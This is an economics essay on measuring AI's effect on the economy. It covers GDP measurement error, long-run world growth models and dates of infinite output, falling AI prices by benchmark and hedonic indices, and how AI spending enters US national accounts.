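Firms adopting AI are making investments of this kind. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists datasets, prompt libraries, internal testing systems and redesigned routines, most of which firms record as ordinary costs. It predicts that industries that adopt AI early will look weak at first and strong later. Flat productivity figures in the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against AI's impact, and part of any later jump could be a return on spending that firms had not recorded as investment.

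Korinek and McKelvey accept that past measurement errors were too small to explain the slowdown, and they do not claim that errors in measuring AI matter much for GDP today. But they argue that the limit that kept earlier errors small may not apply to AI. Better computers made workers more productive, and free online services needed people's time and attention, so human activity limited the gains from both. AI could replace labour, and the number of available people would then no longer limit how much it adds.

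AI's share of the economy is also rising, so any error in measuring its growth has a larger effect on measured growth of the whole economy. US computer production, by contrast, was shrinking as a share of output when the error in measured computer prices grew. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the value added of the US AI sector, before any quality adjustment, rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, or from about 0.15% of GDP to 0.8%.

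As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI's quality improvements would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if those improvements had passed fully into final products. A measurement error that doubled in a year could hide a large acceleration. The true figure is probably far lower, because other firms buy most AI output as an input, and a better model does not improve their products by the same proportion.

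If AI replaces labour, its contribution could also become easier to see. Korinek and McKelvey expect that buyers may start to compare the price of AI with human wages instead of with the price of last year's models. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and growth in AI output would show up directly in spending, so errors in the deflator would matter less.

Whether that happens depends partly on how statisticians treat the switch from people to AI. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract and an AI service provides one just as good for $10. If statisticians treat the two as the same product, they record a 99% fall in price and no change in output. If they treat them as different products and link the new one in, as they did with imported computers, they record the $990 fall in spending as a fall in real output, even though the client gets an equally good contract.

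## What do centuries of growth data say about acceleration?

Official US productivity statistics cover less than a century, which is too short to show whether growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Some forecasters therefore use estimates of world output that go back thousands of years. In these estimates, growth averaged less than 0.1% a year until about 1500 and has averaged more than 3% a year since 1950. If growth has sped up that much before, it might do so again, perhaps because of AI.

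### Estimating output that nobody recorded

Historians estimate early world output by multiplying estimates of population and output per person. Most population estimates for the years before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Other estimates are similar, but this is little evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's work. Roodman takes error margins from a database built for climate modelling: 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

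For output per person, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious sets of estimates. One is by the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates start in the year 1 and jump to 1000 and then 1500. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* still draws on them. Some of the early figures are assumptions. According to De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), Maddison assumed that between 1500 and 1820 output per person did not change in Asia and Africa, but grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2% a year in western Europe.

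De Long's own series, the second candidate, goes back to one million BC. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of output per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relation held in earlier times and used it to infer output per person from population growth. Roodman objects that the relation may not hold for earlier millennia, because it comes from a period when the world was escaping the conditions that Thomas Malthus described, in which population grows until people are back at bare subsistence. Between the years 1 and 1000, output per person rises 22% by De Long's method but falls 3% by Maddison's.

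Newer research has revised the figures again. Felice reports in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* that Europe's output per person was probably over $1,000 in 1500, compared with Maddison's estimate of $771. The higher figure implies that growth was faster in the five centuries before 1500, and slower in the three centuries after, than Maddison estimated.

These disputes affect total output less than one might expect, because early growth in output came mostly from population. In the series Roodman assembled, mainly from Maddison's figures, output per person rises from an assumed subsistence level of $400 in 10,000 BC to $467 in the year 1, while population rises 42-fold.

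### De Long's allowance for new goods

De Long published his estimates with and without an allowance for new kinds of goods, which Maddison's method ignores. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, this means that the range of goods has grown fourfold and that real output has grown four times as much as purchasing power. He therefore "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four.

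| World output per person, 1990 dollars | 1500 | 1800 | 2000 | Growth per year, 1500–1800 | Growth per year, 1800–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the allowance | 512 | 722 | 6,103 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| With the allowance | 138 | 195 | 6,539 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The allowance adds 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800 and nothing before, so it sharpens the break at the Industrial Revolution by assumption. Roodman leaves it out because products also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can estimate. The adjusted figure for 1800 is also less than half of Maddison's subsistence level, so it can't describe how much food people had. Hulten raised this objection to projecting large price errors back in time.

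### Growth that feeds on itself

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a reason why growth should speed up. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. He also assumes that population grows to the limit that technology allows, so better technology supports more people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to its size.

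Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC onwards. He estimated that population growth rose in proportion to population raised to the power of 1.0, or 1.2 if the data stop in 1960, before growth began to slow.

Kremer also compares regions, which does not require a time series. Rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World around 10,000 BC. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land should have been ahead when contact resumed around 1500, and they were. The Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and mainland Australia 0.03, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang. Four regions would fall in the right order by luck 1 time in 24. The sizes of the differences fit less well, since a model that matches the Old World predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas.

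Kremer's model is one of a family in which

growth rate of output = s × output^b

where s is a constant. If b is zero, output grows at a steady rate. If b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. With growth of 3% today and b at 0.5, the first doubling takes about 20 years, the second 14 and the third 10. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The equation makes output^(−b) fall by the same amount, b × s, every year, and output is infinite when it reaches zero. This gives

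years until output is infinite = 1 ÷ (b × today's growth rate)

which is 67 years in the example. If b is 0.25 instead, it is 133 years. If b is 0.5 but true growth is 4% and statisticians record only 3%, it is 50 years. A missed percentage point today therefore shifts the date by 17 years, while halving b shifts it by 67, and estimates of b depend on the oldest and worst data.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and got an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population can't become infinite, so the model had to fail by that date. The population growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since roughly halved.

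### Steps instead of a curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the same history into a few periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and industrial growth is still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. This version fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, but it also has more adjustable parameters.

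If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, output will double about every two weeks. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate, but it rests on three jumps, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. A second version, which adds four exponentials together, fits almost as well and gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also used De Long's series with the new-goods allowance, in which output doubled about every 15 years between 1950 and 2000. Without the allowance, doubling took nearly 18 years.

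Whether growth has followed steps or a hyperbola matters for forecasting. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that steps imply slower growth than a hyperbola while the current period lasts, then possibly a sudden change to much faster growth.

### Roodman's model and its date

Roodman's model adds a random shock at every moment and carries its effects into later growth. This lets it represent the lasting effects of a plague or an early invention, which a fixed curve cannot do, and it produces a probability distribution over possible futures. Fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives an estimate for b of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the median simulated future, output becomes infinite in 2047. The model's probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

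The choice of data changes the date considerably:

| Data start | Figures used after 1950 | b | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |
| 10,000 BC | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 1 million BC | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BC | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman mildly prefers the first row, because short-term swings in annual data can bias b downwards and because language probably changed how technology develops. Raising or lowering the early figures by their full error margins moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it is a weak check on errors in when growth sped up.

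Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast, because infinite output would violate the laws of physics and the model ignores natural resources. When he simulated a related economy in which production uses up resources, output took off and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable, in either direction, than the last two centuries suggest. The model also fails one of his statistical tests. Its errors should be independent of one another, but output was persistently above its predictions during the first century of industrialisation and has been persistently below them since 1960.

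### Steady acceleration or a single break?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, started the main debate over this evidence. Growth rates calculated from Roodman's series show the problem:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 0.01% |
| 4000 BC–1 | 0.08% |
| 1–1500 | 0.08% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
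| 1950–1970 | 4.9% |
| 1970–2019 | 3.5% |

Output was 27 times as large in AD 1 as in 4000 BC. With b at 0.55, its growth rate should have been about six times as high as in 4000 BC, but average growth over the next 1,500 years was no higher than before.

In the comments on his post, Garfinkel reports a regression on population up to 1700 that puts b between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes slowing growth, growth at a steady rate, and a hyperbola almost as steep as Roodman's. He adds that the data are too poor for the result to be strong evidence either way. He considers it at least as plausible that foraging, farming and industrial economies each had its own limits on growth. Farmers could accumulate animals and cleared land, which foragers could not, and industrial economies added fossil fuels and organised research. Some of the growth after 1500 also came from the one-time arrival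 of potatoes and maize from the Americas. De Long took a similar view in a 2013 post, *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, which places the great break in the long nineteenth century.

Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel with a comparison over longer periods. Output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years. Roodman's series shows only 49-fold growth, and nobody thinks the estimates are wrong by enough to close that gap. Christiano conceded that the result is sensitive to the figure for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate implies 100-fold growth, which is much easier to believe. The comparison also depends on the very slow growth before 4000 BC. It is good evidence that growth sped up at some point after 10,000 BC, but the spread of farming would explain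 that without any steady acceleration afterwards.

Roodman replied that b does not have to equal one, as it does in Kremer's model, because any value above zero leads to infinity. He accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, but pointed out that Hanson's steps also lead to an explosive future. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the acceleration story, which he has relied on in his own writing about AI. The data do seem ambiguous for the period before 1500.

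### The slowdown since 1970

Recent growth is a more serious problem for the hyperbola, because the data are much better. At the size of the world economy in 2019, Roodman's fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%. Putting 2.9% into the formula above, with b still at 0.55, moves the date of infinite output from the 2040s to the early 2080s. Measurement error cannot plausibly explain the gap, since statisticians would have to be missing about four percentage points of growth a year, and even De Long's generous allowance adds only 0.7 points.

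Kokotajlo notes in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* that the model's predicted date, like the date for fusion power, has kept moving further into the future for several decades. He would make the median later and the range wider.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reconciles the theory with steady growth. Growth accelerates when extra output leads to more people, who have more ideas. In the last century and a half, people who became richer began to have fewer children, which broke this loop, so the theory then predicts steady growth. AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for machines that do research. This is a good defence of the mechanism, but it undermines the date predicted by fitting a curve to the whole record, because that method requires assuming that the loop never broke.

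### What this adds to a prior

The growth rate has risen about fortyfold since the Middle Ages, and people in 1700 who extrapolated from their own past would not have predicted this increase. The record is most useful as evidence against the argument that growth far above 3% is very unlikely because it would be unprecedented.

Christiano suggests treating accelerations as random events with a significant chance of occurring during each doubling of output. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC. Counting farming and industry as two accelerations gives roughly a one in eight chance per doubling, which takes about 23 years at 3% growth. Two events are far too few to estimate a precise rate, and Christiano accepts that decades of slowing growth make stagnation more likely than the long record alone implies. A starting estimate of about 10% per generation therefore seems reasonable.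 The case for a higher estimate depends mainly on whether AI can turn output into more research, which we can't learn from ancient population figures.

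## How fast is AI getting better and cheaper?

How much research AI could take over depends on what it can do and what it costs to run. Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7% to more than 99% a year. All are based on prices published by AI companies, and they differ mainly in what they hold constant.

Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each model has a list price per million tokens, but a token from a new model can be worth more than one from an old model, and a statistician comparing their prices has to decide how much more.

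### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Researchers can measure how fast AI is getting cheaper without putting a value on quality. They pick a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it, and repeat the search later. Because the score stays fixed, any fall in cost is a fall in price at constant quality. Nordhaus did much the same for light when he tracked the price of a lumen-hour from candles to bulbs.

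*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, applies this method to five AI benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

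In that example, the cost fell at a rate of about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. They fall 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. Nils Lehr, in a comment on the summary, adds that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss, so subsidies may also explain part of the fall. Buyers do pay the subsidised price, but a forecaster cannot expect subsidies to keep growing.

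How fast costs fall also depends on the subject. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell somewhat more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete the benchmark. Their estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. Including every model almost halved the rate. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores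 and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer. An existing level of performance therefore gets cheaper while the highest available level gets more expensive. About half the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per test. Anyone who looks only at record scores will overestimate how much AI has improved for a user with a fixed budget.

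The widest range comes from an earlier Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier and colleagues. They tracked the price per token of matching particular older models' scores and found that it fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. The top of that range seems to come from one short series in their price table. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December 2024. Their trend for those seven months, fitted to four models, is a fall of nearly 900-fold a year. Nobody should expect a price to keep falling that fast. The price of matching the original GPT-4's score on the same test fell 40-fold a year over a 21-month series.

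### Pricing the whole market

To adjust AI spending for price changes, statisticians need a price index that covers all the AI products people buy. The OECD built one using data on model characteristics, prices and providers, and it covers other media as well as text. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) reports that this index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58% a year.

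Zhu made the most detailed attempt so far to measure how fast models that produce text and code are getting better and cheaper. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly recovered month by month from archived web pages. To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability number for each of 782 models. Both prices and a capability number are available for 500 models.

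Zhu calculated a matched-model index, which follows each model's price over time. It fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logs) from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu also calculated a hedonic index by regressing the log of price on capability in overlapping 13-month windows. That index fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs).

The gap has the same cause as the one that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found for Intel's chips: developers seldom cut the price of an old model when a better one arrives. The regression separates the two parts of the change:

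change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − (price premium for capability × change in average capability)

In logs, the average list price rose 0.07 a year. The models on sale also became more capable, and at the premium buyers paid for capability, this improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The measured quality-adjusted price therefore fell 0.51 a year, entirely because the models on sale were better.

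The decline also came in a few steps. Half of it happened in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. The index fell 56% over the last eleven months of 2025. For January to July 2026, the central estimate is a 5% rise. The interval for those seven months includes a fall of up to 17%, but at the average pace of 2025 the index would have fallen about 40%. So prices may still have been falling in 2026, but probably much more slowly by this measure.

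### Why the estimates differ

A fall of g a year in logs means that prices drop by 1 − e^(−g), and a thirteenfold fall leaves one thirteenth of the original price. On a common scale the results are:

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own tokens | January 2025 – July 2026 | 7% | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens, all models | January 2025 – July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
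| OECD | Several media, all models | March 2023 – January 2025 | 58% | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Completed tests, cheapest models | April 2024 – November 2025 | 80–90% | 5–10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Completed tests, cheapest model | 2023–2026 | 92% | 13 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens, cheapest model | 2021–2025 | 89–99.9% | 9–900 |

A cheap new model immediately lowers the minimum price of every benchmark score it can reach, but it barely changes the average price across hundreds of models. Many buyers do not choose the cheapest model. Zhu reports that Mert Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between models of similar capability, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A cheap model that is good at science questions may be slow, or poor at the work a particular buyer needs.

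This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. The lowest price per token among models more capable than the typical model of January 2025 fell 37% a year. With a higher capability threshold it fell 57% a year, and both rates are far below 92%.

The weights may matter more, because Zhu's main index counts a listing that nobody uses as much as a popular one. It does so because no public spending figures cover the full period. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, a hedonic index fell 86% a year, and 95% when Zhu weighted the models by the tokens they processed. These rates are similar to those from the threshold studies. They come from one marketplace in one year, so they cannot replace the main result, but they are a good reason to suspect that 40% understates the fall for the models people use.

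A model's price per token doesn't determine what a task costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in 32% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more in total, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens. Even for the same model and question, the length of the reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs.

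An index of token prices overstates the fall in the cost of work if newer models use more tokens to reason, and understates it if they need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. The threshold studies by Roodman and by Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens used, so they are better guides to the cost of completing a test.

Zhu tried to build a whole-market price index per completed task but could not tell whether the price rose or fell. One version rises 0.79 log units a year and another falls 0.48, and the intervals for both include zero. Zhu had token counts from only a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study. The result is too imprecise to be evidence against a thirteenfold fall.

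Estimates of how fast prices are falling can depend on the period they cover. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower than Cottier's partly because their data start later and miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But Roodman and Bye find rough evidence that costs have fallen about thirteenfold a year ever since OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021. Over a short period, moving the start date by a month or two can change the estimate. If Zhu's series starts in February 2025 instead of January, the estimated annual fall is 35% rather than 40%.

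Changing the data source can affect an estimate as much as changing the period. The first version of Zhu's paper reported that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, about 52%, because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages. Almost every listing in the sample changed between July and August, but for models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. When Zhu removed August, the estimated fall dropped to 0.51 log points a year, about 40%.

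A threshold study is the better starting point for estimating when AI will do a particular job for less than a person's wage. Converting spending into real output requires a price index for the whole market, and the choice between the two measures greatly affects the result. In Korinek and McKelvey's data, spending on AI computing rose about 2.4-fold a year. That implies real output grew about fourfold a year if prices fell 40% a year, but about 31-fold if they fell thirteenfold.

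### Putting capability on a scale

All the estimates except the matched-model index need a measure of quality. A single benchmark cannot provide one for long. It may be too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, and no benchmark has scores for every model. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. In Zhu's version,

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a × (capability − difficulty) + error

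where the score is the fraction of marks a model earns, *difficulty* belongs to the benchmark, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Setting the error aside, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. With enough overlapping scores, a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. Zhu links older and newer models through ten benchmarks, each with scores from models released before and after July 2024.

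Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known scale of this kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Three weeks before, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had put its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both at 166. Part of the eight-point gain may be due to a new statistical model that Epoch AI adopted for the index between the two reports. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

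The index alone can't show whether eight points is a lot. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model it had tested, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models have much longer horizons.

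Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but a time horizon still depends on the choice of tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of all two-hour tasks, which is too often for most employers. Long tasks are also expensive to set up and time, so as models improve, the estimate depends on fewer and fewer tasks.

### The same ranking with different distances

A capability scale can rank models correctly but get the distances between them wrong, and a price index depends on those distances. Suppose model A costs $1 and model B, which is one point more capable, costs $2. Model C is then released at $2 and is one point more capable than B. Since one point of capability used to double the price, a model as capable as C would have cost $4, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen 50%.

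Now suppose the ranking and the prices stay the same, but a revised set of benchmarks puts B two points above A, while C remains one point above B. Two points now double the price, so one point raises it by 41%. A model as good as C would have cost $2.83, so the price has fallen only 29%.

Zhu found this in real data while checking for contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions are in a model's training text, so the model can score well by remembering the answers. The most direct check is to compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten linking benchmarks are older than nearly all the models. Zhu instead tested whether models of equal overall capability scored differently on a benchmark depending on their year of release. Scores differed by year on six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the test. Contamination would produce this pattern,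 but so could other differences between models from different years.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the measured price fall shrank. By how much depends on how one treats the error in each model's estimated capability:

| Treatment of error in capability | Annual price fall, all ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
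|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation with random draws from the range of plausible capabilities (Zhu's choice in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered at the same time | 53% | 30% |
| Take the estimates at face value | 59% | 32% |

As in the example with models A, B and C, the premium for a given step in capability changed but the average gain in capability did not. If the estimates are taken at face value, the premium halved. With random draws it changed less, and the difference between 40% and 29% could be due to chance. The method Zhu chose in advance probably understates the price fall when all ten benchmarks are included, because its random draws ignore prices and so weaken the measured link between price and capability.

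Zhu does not know whether keeping or dropping the suspect benchmarks is right, and the list of benchmarks to drop came from the same audit that raised the suspicion. The smaller figures are therefore not corrections of the larger ones. All six central estimates are at least four times the matched-model rate, but without the suspect benchmarks, two of the three intervals include a fall of zero.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to detect a speed-up on a capability index. These scales are fairly reliable for ranking models, such as judging whether Claude Fable 5.2 is the best. They are less reliable for judging whether it was a bigger advance than earlier models, which depends on the distances between scores. A bend in the trend could come from faster progress or from a change in which benchmarks link the old models to the new ones.

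Threshold studies do not need a scale, because they use one score on one test at a time. Contamination can still distort their results. A small, cheap model trained on the test questions may reach the score without the ability the test is meant to measure, and a search for the cheapest model that reaches the score will select it.

### Perfect scores and useful work

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer show which model is better. In Zhu's data, models had scored within five percentage points of the maximum on three benchmarks and within ten points on six.

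Perfect scores also cause a problem because the formula for capability turns 100% into infinity, so the researcher has to replace it with a slightly lower score. The formula gives 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% therefore adds 2.3, more than the difference between 50% and 90%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the new version of Epoch AI's index. Zhu used 99.9%, and using 99.95% instead hardly changed the price index.

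Zhu found that the scale's typical errors were less than half as large for the most capable fifth of models as for the least capable fifth, because developers and testers run the newest models on more benchmarks. Those error estimates hold only if the benchmarks are sound. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in autumn 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on the other four.

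Even a sound benchmark may be a poor measure of useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test of six models on tasks from the group's own work in November 2026. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard it expects of employees. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so the result may not hold for other jobs.

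The cost of useful work may also fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, points out that finished work requires retries, checks and often a person to approve the result. Suppose a report takes $1 of AI use and $9 of a person's time to check. If the price of AI falls thirteenfold, the total cost falls from $10 to about $9.08, or 9%. For the cost to fall much further, models would have to become reliable enough for people to spend less time checking their work.

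## How does AI appear in the national accounts?

Whether a dollar of AI spending adds to US GDP depends on who spends it, what they buy and where it was made.

### Following a dollar of AI spending

One way to calculate GDP is to add up what final buyers spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

| Spending | How statisticians record it | Direct effect on US GDP |
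|---|---|---|
| A company puts up a data centre | Investment | Adds |
| It fills the building with imported servers | Investment and imports | Cancels out |
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Consumption | Adds |
| A foreign firm rents servers in the US | Exports | Adds |
| A developer rents servers to train a model | Research investment, if the developer reports it as research | Adds |
| A software firm pays for an AI coding tool | Intermediate input (a cost of production) | None |
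| Someone uses a free chatbot | Not recorded | None |

Much of the equipment in US data centres is imported, so it adds nothing to GDP on balance, because it counts as investment but is then subtracted as imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that installing one top-end rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. The rack accounts for about two thirds of that, so if a company imports it, GDP rises by only about $1.5 million. This figure may be slightly too low, because American firms design most AI chips and have them made in Asia, and statisticians may miss part of the designers' profits.

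When a firm buys AI to use in production, GDP counts the AI only as part of the value of what the firm sells. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software firm that pays $25 for an AI coding tool and sells a program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the software firm $75. If the software firm had written the same program without AI and sold it for $100, GDP would have risen by the same amount. The tool raises real GDP only if the firm produces more with it, or if the program gets cheaper or better and the deflator reflects that.

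The same work can count as an intermediate input or as investment, depending on how a firm obtains it. Highfill and colleagues also describe a telecoms company that does $50 of research on an AI customer-service system and $50 of work building it. Both count as investment, so GDP rises by $100. If the company had paid an outside provider a monthly fee for such a system, the fee would have counted as an intermediate input.

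Model training falls between these cases. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates research investment from surveys in which companies report their own spending, so a training run counts only if the developer classes it as research. Statisticians generally value such in-house research at cost. A $1 billion training run classed as research therefore adds $1 billion to nominal GDP, however useful the model turns out to be.

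Free use of AI is a large gap in the national accounts. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025 that imply only about 4% of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription. Researchers use surveys of consumer surplus to try to estimate what the other users gain. When employees use free AI at work, nobody records that input, so any extra output looks like TFP growth.

AI could lower the measured output of public services. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statisticians often value these services by what they cost to provide. If a benefits office uses AI to process the same number of claims with fewer staff, its costs fall, and a cost-based measure records less output.

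### How much AI has added to growth

US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that this investment accounted for 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of the year, and some commentators concluded that AI had caused most or all of the economy's growth.

Subtracting imports shrinks this contribution considerably. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth in the first quarter before subtracting technology imports, but almost 0.3 points after subtracting them. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the nine months, the net contribution was roughly 15% to 20% of GDP growth. The investment bank Evercore ISI got a similar result for the first half of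 the year, but its figure would have been 70% without subtracting imports. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports a more recent estimate of about one third. These shares are comparable only if imports are treated the same way in each.

These figures cover only investment. Carpinelli and colleagues also added up what technology industries produced, including services, and found that it contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first two quarters of 2025, or about 40% of growth. Their measure includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

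They expect AI services soon to add about as much to GDP as the investment has. A rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at quoted cloud prices, so a fully used data centre could earn back its cost within about a year. But this revenue adds directly to GDP only if final buyers pay it. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final buyers pay a large share, while Korinek and McKelvey treat most AI output as an intermediate input. No available data show which assumption is right. Training may explain part of the difference, because a developer that rents servers for research is a final buyer.

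None of this spending shows that AI has made other industries more productive. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

### When software prices seemed to rise 73%

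AI can also distort the deflators for other products. From November 2025 to March 2026, the official price index for consumer software rose about 20%, an annual rate of 73%. It had fallen about 5% a year for most of the previous 25 years.

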